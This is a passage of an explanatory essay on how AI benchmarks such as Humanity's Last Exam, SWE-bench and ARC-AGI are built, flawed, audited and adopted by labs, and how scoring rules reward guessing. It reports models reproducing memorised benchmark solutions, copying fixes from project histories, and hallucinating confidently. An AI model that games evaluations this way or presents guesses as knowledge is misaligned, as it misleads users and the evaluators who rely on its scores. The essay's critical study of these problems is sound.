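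On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8.0%. The organisers had used all three models to screen out questions that models could answer, so low scores were almost inevitable. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the scores are low "partially by design", yet its abstract presents them as evidence of "a marked gap" between models and human experts. Scores on questions selected this way are poor evidence of the size of such a gap, though there may well have been one.

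Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also selects for questions with wrong answer keys. A model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% before anyone reviews them.

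Reducing a benchmark to a single headline number also discards information. *Humanity's Last Exam* measured calibration as well as accuracy by asking each model how confident it was in its answers. A well-calibrated model is right half the time when it reports 50% confidence. Most models were badly overconfident, with calibration errors above 70%. This overconfidence may matter more to users than whether a model can translate a Palmyrene inscription, which is one of the exam's questions. But people often reduce the exam to its accuracy score, as *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes. Campolo gives the earlier example of GLUE, whose makers advertised "a single number target metric" that was the unweighted average of scores on nine tasks.

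Automatic grading makes a test cheap to run, which is partly how Scale AI promotes the exam. The organisers prohibited open-ended questions, asked for short answers and used another model, o3-mini, to check each response against the answer key. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. The organisers emphasised mathematics because they thought it tested deep reasoning, but the format also suits subjects in which experts agree on short answers.

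Automatic checks can also lead benchmark makers to include trivial demands. Heiner criticises IFEval, a popular test of how well models follow instructions, for requests such as writing without commas. A program can check that easily, but users seldom ask for it.

A memorable name probably helps too, though the evidence is anecdotal. According to Baack and colleagues, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) first planned to call it "Humanity's Last Stand". The preprint described the test as the final academic benchmark of its kind. The version published in *Nature* leaves the name out of the title, mostly calls the test HLE, and announces HLE-Rolling, which the organisers will keep updating with new questions. Labs might still have adopted such a broad and difficult exam even under a duller name.

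### Who checks the answers?

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. Reviewers mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines. They spent only a few minutes on each, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for science, then used human reviewers and AI to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions. In July 2025 it estimated that 29% of them (± 3.7 percentage points) had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so errors at this rate would affect roughly 5% of all its questions if the other subjects had no errors.

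More than 60% of the exam's mentions in developers' 2025 release announcements came after FutureHouse reported this finding. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality has little effect on its popularity. Developers clearly didn't abandon the exam, but the figure is less striking than it looks. The exam had been public for only about six months when FutureHouse reported, so at a steady rate of use, nearly half of the mentions would have come later anyway.

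The organisers replied in the *Nature* paper that they had recruited students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions, and had revised or removed questions with similar faults after the first round. From the second round, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. On a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18% when several experts reviewed each question, but 25% when a single objection was enough to count. The organisers think this difference in method explains much of FutureHouse's higher figure. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the old paper or basic concept that showed the answer was valid.

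They also defended some answers that outsiders couldn't confirm. Some of these answers came from contributors' own experiments and were hard to find in the literature. For some multiple-choice questions, the answer only had to be the most plausible option listed, but critics had looked for one that was correct without qualification.

The reply makes FutureHouse's figure look somewhat high, but the reply's own disagreement rate of 15.4% still amounts to 385 questions. An answer that depends on one contributor's laboratory experience is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that every solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

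Later audits suggest that the problem extends beyond chemistry and biology. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions, most requiring multi-step reasoning, and found 16 with incorrect or unphysical answers. That share is close to the organisers' own estimate for the whole exam, although the 99 questions weren't a random sample.

Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The uncertain group includes questions the team lacked the expertise to settle, so these numbers aren't an error rate. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. On questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong, the models gained 30 to 40 points. Some of the gain may come from the method, because the team used leading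 models' answers to help find and fix errors, though human experts made the final decisions. Alibaba also develops its own models and benefits when models look more capable.

Checking is slow partly because experts disagree. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 rejected answers from four benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, to decide whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (29%), each of which needed a third review to settle. This supports the organisers' argument for using several reviewers, but it also shows why few makers would want to pay for them.

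### Maintenance and retirement

A new benchmark can bring its makers a paper, citations and press coverage. Correcting 50 answers in an old one brings much less, and makes new scores harder to compare with the scores labs have already advertised. Makers who retire a test that people still cite may even lose some recognition. Zhai and colleagues observe that researchers have focused less on checking benchmarks after release than on designing them.

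Humanity's Last Exam rewarded people for reporting errors, removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search, and promised to move users to HLE-Rolling once errors in the original began to limit scores. NeurIPS (2026) requires new datasets to come with machine-readable documentation of how they were made and what their limitations are. This should help people choose a suitable dataset, but it doesn't pay anyone to keep the answers correct.

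Errors in a benchmark's answers matter more as scores rise. When GPT-4o scored 2.7%, a few hundred disputed answers hardly changed the conclusion that it had failed the exam. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had reached 49.8% without tools, according to ddxgz's blog post *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*. If 15% of the benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score only about 85%. Heiner points out that a lab may not discover which tasks are broken until its model has solved most of the others. Until then, the lab may be training its models to match the mistakes.

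## How a benchmark becomes a lab's target

A benchmark that comes to influence a lab's priorities usually goes through several stages first. Someone gets a striking score, rival companies report scores of their own, labs track the score while developing models and train on similar tasks, and buyers and journalists begin to quote it. Much of this happens in public, but outsiders have to infer the decisions inside labs from what staff say and which scores rise. One unusually well-documented example is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark that researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023.

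### A real bug and its hidden tests

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real change to an open-source program. One began as a bug report about SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The function kernS crashed when a user gave it the expression (2*x)/(x-1), because it used a variable before giving that variable a value. The model receives this report and SymPy's code from before the repair. It must write a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The patch might set the variable earlier in the function.

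A grading program then applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. One test gives kernS the same expression and checks that it returns the right formula. This test failed before the human repair and passed after it. Other tests passed both before and after the repair, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected its tasks mostly automatically. It started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the human solution changed about 33 of them. Older coding tests such as HumanEval mostly required a few self-contained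 lines.

The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that needed editing. The models had to write a patch from a selection of files, without exploring the project or running its tests, so the low scores were due to the crude setup as well as the weak models.

### Devin and the early agents

People mostly ignored SWE-bench until the start-up Cognition launched a coding agent called Devin in March 2024, according to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, the notes to a podcast interview with co-creator John Yang. Two weeks before the launch, someone at Cognition had emailed Yang to say they had "a good number". According to the notes, the launch started an arms race among coding agents. Yang was well placed to see this happen, but his memory alone isn't enough to tell how many people would have adopted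 the benchmark without Devin.

For those five months, SWE-bench's makers controlled everything about it except whether anyone used it. They tried to attract users by releasing 19,000 training tasks from 37 other projects and a Lite version, with 300 easier tasks, that was explicitly meant to encourage adoption.

Much of the early progress on SWE-bench came from better harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools and control what it remembers. The Princeton group's harness, SWE-agent, let a model work inside a project step by step. *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) describes another system, MAGIS, which divided the work among several agents with different roles. On the Lite version of the benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. By August 2024 the best agents had reached 20% on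 the full test and 43% on Lite. Academics and start-ups could make gains like these without training a model, which probably helped SWE-bench spread before the labs adopted it.

### OpenAI edits the test

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gave a safety reason for the company's interest in the benchmark. OpenAI wanted to know how well models could work on their own, as part of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. It found that SWE-bench underestimated the models because some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a scikit-learn user reported that the library ignored a setting. The hidden test required the program to display a particular two-sentence warning, which the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

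OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI selected 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

With the best openly available harness, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set was easier in one respect, since the share of tasks that would take an engineer over an hour fell from about 22% to 9%. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect from removing impossible tasks.

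Yang and Carlos Jimenez, who led the original paper, also co-authored Verified, but its release gave OpenAI much of the power over the test. Academics had supplied the tasks, and OpenAI, which could afford three expert reviews of each one, decided which to keep. OpenAI also declared that Verified superseded both earlier versions.

### How the score spread

Verified became a standard number in release announcements and was among the 15 tests that developers reported most often in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese labs competing for small leads. Some of these leads meant very little, since a difference of 0.1 percentage points on 500 tasks is half a task. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, found that changing the harness could move GPT-5's score by up to 11%. Epoch AI also notes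 that OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical problems.

A test spreads partly through rivals' announcements. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in a single week of September 2026. Google stated that it had taken a competitor's score on one test directly from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's table contained a run of four numbers identical to a run in Anthropic's, which strongly suggests copying. Once a rival has published a score, a lab can fill most of a comparison table by running only its own model. The lab then plausibly feels pressure to improve its score, because its own model appears in the same row, though this is an inference.

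There is some direct evidence that labs track these scores internally. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified for this internal tracking, and the company's framework calls for tests before, during and after training. In a Latent Space podcast interview, *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI's Olivia Watkins called the benchmark one of the field's "North Star" coding benchmarks. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said a test becomes popular when it measures something important and models get perhaps 20% of it right, because people then have something to improve their models on. Neither said how much staff or computing time OpenAI devoted to raising the score.

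Buyers also pay attention to benchmarks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that SWE-bench Verified scores became common in sales presentations and that the trade press treated them as proof that a model was ready for business use. It cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model. The survey supports a general link between benchmarks and purchases, but it doesn't show that a higher SWE-bench score won anyone a contract.

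A buyer who takes the score literally will probably expect too much. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an experiment in which the projects' maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests and would have rejected about half. METR, which evaluates AI models, cautions that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

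### OpenAI withdraws its benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision.

First, many of the remaining tasks were unfair. OpenAI took 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test required a function named get_annotation, so a patch that solved the problem but used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for a strong model, so 59.4% isn't the error rate for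 the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. If no model could pass the faulty tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, not far above the record.

Second, the models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that setting, but the task didn't mention it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the problem and the human-written fix. This could happen without deliberate cheating, because the tasks came from public code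 that labs use for training.

The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make a lab's rivals look better than they are. But the podcast's hosts pointed out that Google's Gemini 3 was ahead of OpenAI's own models on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended. The hosts also reported that SWE-bench's original creators disputed how much of Verified remained useful, putting the realistic maximum score at 87% to 95%, which would have left room for progress.

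SWE-bench Verified remained in use after OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Anthropic's later announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 covered the test, with a footnote acknowledging that Anthropic's checks had flagged some problems as possibly memorised. Epoch AI also kept the test on its website, though its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

### SWE-bench Pro lasts five months

Scale AI, the data company that co-organised Humanity's Last Exam, made SWE-bench Pro. Its 731 public tasks are longer and cover four programming languages. Yang said Scale AI had used the SWE-bench name without his blessing, though he didn't mind and called SWE-bench Pro a great benchmark. The academics who made the name valuable evidently had little control over who used it.

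Other organisations followed the labs to SWE-Bench Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced that its public dashboard would track the benchmark because developers were moving to it. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited Pro as well. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers reviewed these tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation OpenAI had made five months before.

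If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would have scored 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some faults make a task too easy. The engineers found that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Memorisation may also have helped. OpenAI had warned in a note to its April announcement of GPT-5.5 that labs had seen evidence of it on Pro.

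Others found these problems before OpenAI did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* contains an audit by an independent programmer, who judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. He reported this to the benchmark's makers and got no reply. Anyone could audit Pro, but a major lab's findings had much more influence than an outsider's.

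By September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all publishing scores on another coding test, DeepSWE. The scores ranged from 67.4% to 75.4%.

### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI took longer to reach the labs. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. Chollet meant them to test whether a system can handle problems unlike any it has seen.

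As people often say, labs probably paid little attention to ARC-AGI until 2024, when the ARC Prize competition began and OpenAI announced its result with o3. The evidence for this is indirect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the best GPT models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Low scores alone could mean that labs had tried and failed. But simple programs that searched through possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier, and a lab that badly wanted a high score could have combined its model with that kind of search.

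In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept private. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, which would have cost about $456,000 at retail prices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the results with ARC Prize at a company event. OpenAI had trained the preview version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. It released a different version of o3 to customers in April 2025.

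ARC Prize had more power here than SWE-bench's makers did, because it held private puzzles and OpenAI needed it to confirm the score. It has also kept replacing the test. ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on it in the 2026 competition. The winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent into small games without telling it the rules or the goal.

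OpenAI paid close attention to ARC-AGI-3. Its staff were "puzzled" when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score partly to the official harness. OpenAI's own harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense the record of a long game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's system. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score, according to EconoTimes (2026). By December a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a special setup.

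### Training on the test task

OpenAI trained the o3 preview on puzzles like those in the test, but not on the test puzzles themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It differs from contamination because no test answers leak into the training data.

Labs can train a model for a benchmark directly, by adding question-and-answer exercises to its training data or rewriting existing data to resemble the test. They can also do it indirectly. Google and Meta tried different mixtures of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 and chose among them partly by benchmark scores. Both companies described this in their own technical reports, which makes it some of the clearest evidence that benchmarks influence how labs build models.

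Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect on 56 openly available models, using MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time that reports began to mention such practices. They fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the amount of computing used in a model's main training, and c is the point at which models start to do better than chance. α is how quickly accuracy grows after that point. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead after accounting for computing. The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

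The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

Leaked answers could also have produced the newer models' original lead, so the researchers tested that explanation by changing the question format. Two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and the ARC Challenge (science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI), are usually scored by evaluating each possible answer separately, without showing the model a list of options. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. On MMLU, the opposite change cut their lead from 6.8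 points to 0.8. A model that had memorised the answers should have kept more of its advantage when the format changed. The newer models seem mostly to have become better at multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of worked problems may teach a model real mathematics as well as the style of a test. Two models that perform equally after that much practice may have been equally teachable, but one could still have been better at mathematics beforehand. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest models.

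Researchers disagree about whether it is wrong to train a model heavily on a test's type of task. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) treats this as a way to deceive an evaluation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and propose giving all models the same preparation before comparing them. They liken it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers of later Games didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

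Agent developers now make training tasks in bulk. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 tasks for training agents to use a computer's command line. It compares each task with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to look for copied or closely paraphrased problems. A check like this can catch leaked test items, but it isn't meant to stop developers from training on the same kind of task.

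SWE-bench came with 19,000 practice tasks, which encouraged training for the test from the start. This may be less of a problem for a coding test than for MMLU, because many customers want a model that can fix bugs and few need one that is good at multiple-choice questions. Such training makes the score misleading when a model learns habits that pass the tests but don't help the customer.

### Did SWE-bench turn labs towards coding?

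The order of events suggests that SWE-bench did not create the labs' interest in coding. OpenAI researchers had published HumanEval in 2021, and Jimenez and colleagues noted in their 2023 SWE-bench paper that companies were already rapidly deploying coding assistants. SWE-bench then went largely unnoticed until a company wanted a score to advertise its coding product, so commercial interest helped to make the benchmark famous.

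SWE-bench may still have influenced the kind of coding that labs worked on. HumanEval rewarded writing short, self-contained functions, whereas SWE-bench rewarded agents that could find and fix a fault in a large project. Glaese said that Verified had taught OpenAI and the industry a lot, and OpenAI warned in its audit of Pro that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities. But these are general remarks from the company that created Verified, with no example of a project that OpenAI started or dropped because of a score. Labs also had a commercial reason to work on this kind of coding, because a tool that can repair a whole project is worth more than one that completes a line.

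Both trends may also be partly due to how easy code is to check. Jimenez and colleagues chose programming partly because tests can verify a solution automatically, and Glaese said Verified was popular partly because it is easy to score. Automatic checking also makes coding attractive for training, since a program can reward a model for every patch that passes. Labs might therefore have made fast progress on this kind of task even if nobody had published SWE-bench.

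After OpenAI disowned Verified in February 2026, labs moved to Pro and then to DeepSWE. This also supports the commercial explanation, because labs' interest in coding should have weakened if Verified had been sustaining it. Each coding benchmark seems to have been replaceable, although this doesn't show what labs would have done with no good coding benchmark at all. Commercial demand better explains why labs worked on coding. SWE-bench probably had a smaller effect, by directing some of that work towards bugs with tests that a computer can run.

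ARC-AGI is a better example of a benchmark attracting effort by itself, because hardly anyone would pay for solutions to coloured-grid puzzles. OpenAI still trained a model on them, used a great deal of computing power on the test and announced the result at its own event. The puzzles' effect on OpenAI's wider research is less clear. o3 continued a line of reasoning models that began with o1, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without the puzzle training when it published the result, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much that training had contributed to the score.

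## How scoring rules change model behaviour

Benchmark makers choose the questions and decide how many points each reply earns. Some rankings rely on human votes, but most benchmarks compare replies with an answer key and report the percentage correct. This scoring choice determines whether an unsure model should guess.

### When guessing pays

Under plain accuracy, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model therefore never lowers its score by guessing, and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average.

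The maker can change this by deducting L points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) × L

on average, and "I don't know" is still worth 0. Answering pays only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A maker who wants models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds some threshold t should therefore set L = t/(1 − t), which makes L/(1 + L) equal to t.

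For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point by answering, so it should decline. With an 80% chance it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point for a 50% threshold and 9 points for a 90% threshold.

Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know 60 of the answers in a 100-question exam. The first declines the other 40 questions, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model wins on accuracy, 70 to 60. Deducting 3 points for each of its 30 wrong answers lowers its score to −20, so the first model wins with 60.

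### The argument against plain accuracy

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state confidently, arise partly because scoring rules reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

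Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A model that could reliably write true statements could also sort true statements from false ones. They use this link to prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

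Developers try to remove these falsehoods in later training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that many survive because developers also try to raise scores on benchmarks that reward guessing. They examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know".

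Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but a good calibration score doesn't rule out hallucination. A model that gets every question wrong and reports 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

Researchers had already made tests specifically for hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that more of them would help. They contrast hallucination with a model's habit of starting replies with "Certainly". One test is enough to end that habit, because dropping the word does not lower scores on other tests. But a model that stops guessing loses points on almost every popular benchmark. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the makers of existing tests such as SWE-bench to penalise wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold in the instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

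### A trial on four models

The version of the paper published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it declines to answer. The researchers tried this on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, with these results in points per 100 questions:

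| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated 1-point penalty | The same with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 14 | 17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, while one who used the penalised score would adopt it. The safeguard also raised scores when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the decision. Telling the models about the penalty helped even without the safeguard, raising Grok 4's score from 2 to 22.

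Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Penalising wrong answers would reverse the ranking of two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −56.2 points per 100 questions, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

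### Objections to stated penalties

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. They also concede that real users seldom state a confidence threshold. A model could do well on a test that states one and still be bad at judging whether to answer when a user doesn't.

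It is also unclear whether models can follow such a rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more questions, but the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points.

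To test whether the models ignored the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to submit it. The threshold still made almost no difference. So a benchmark maker who counted only refusals could mistake a response to one phrase for good judgement.

These were small models, and the four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did decline more often as the threshold rose. But large models don't follow the rule exactly either. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. In another study, *I-CALM* (2026), the decision to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. An ideal test-taker would treat a reward of t for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, the same as a penalty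 of t/(1 − t) with no reward, but current models are apparently affected by how the rule is worded.

### Did labs and models respond?

Two months after the first version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, the ranking company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark that cited it as a motive. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell models that declining is better than answering wrongly. The main score is

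100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero.

Only three models scored above zero at launch. GPT-5 was joint first on accuracy, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get fully right, or about 49% of all questions, for a score of roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but guessed less, and came first with a score of 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their rule has the awkward feature of giving 0 to a model that declines every question. That score would have ranked fourth out of 36, although no model they tested attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

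The company's main index, which averages ten benchmarks, now includes a test of whether models can recall facts without guessing. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since the penalty for guessing affects a general ranking.

There are fewer signs that labs have changed what they advertise. SimpleQA ranked eighth among the benchmarks in 2025 release announcements, according to Baack and colleagues. But Kalai and colleagues note that people often quote its accuracy as the headline result, contrary to its makers' intentions, and cite Google's Gemini 3 announcement as an example. They also note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score", which penalises errors by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, though fewer people read the system card than the announcement.

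Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. Soon after launch, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to higher accuracy. By the summer of 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 43, and its later rankings put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. A model can raise this score by knowing more or by guessing less. The published scores and accuracies allow a rough separation of the two:

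| Model | Score | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | about 31% | about 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | about 53% | about 40% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% |

The limits for Gemini 4 Carbon are inferred from the fact that it wasn't among the three most accurate models, the lowest of which had an accuracy of 66%. Anthropic's gain came mostly from knowledge. Of the 41 points between its two models, about 32 came from more correct answers and 9 from fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 still answered wrongly on about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about half for Claude 4.1 Opus. The two models missed different questions, so this doesn't prove that the newer one is more inclined to guess, but it isn't evidence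 of greater caution either.

Google's models seem to have become more willing to decline to answer. The timing fits the idea that the benchmark influenced Google, but customer complaints or an unrelated change in training could have had the same effect.

A low rate of false answers doesn't by itself show that a model knows much. In the summer of 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. It presumably declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know, which was probably most of the test.

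### How much each subject counts

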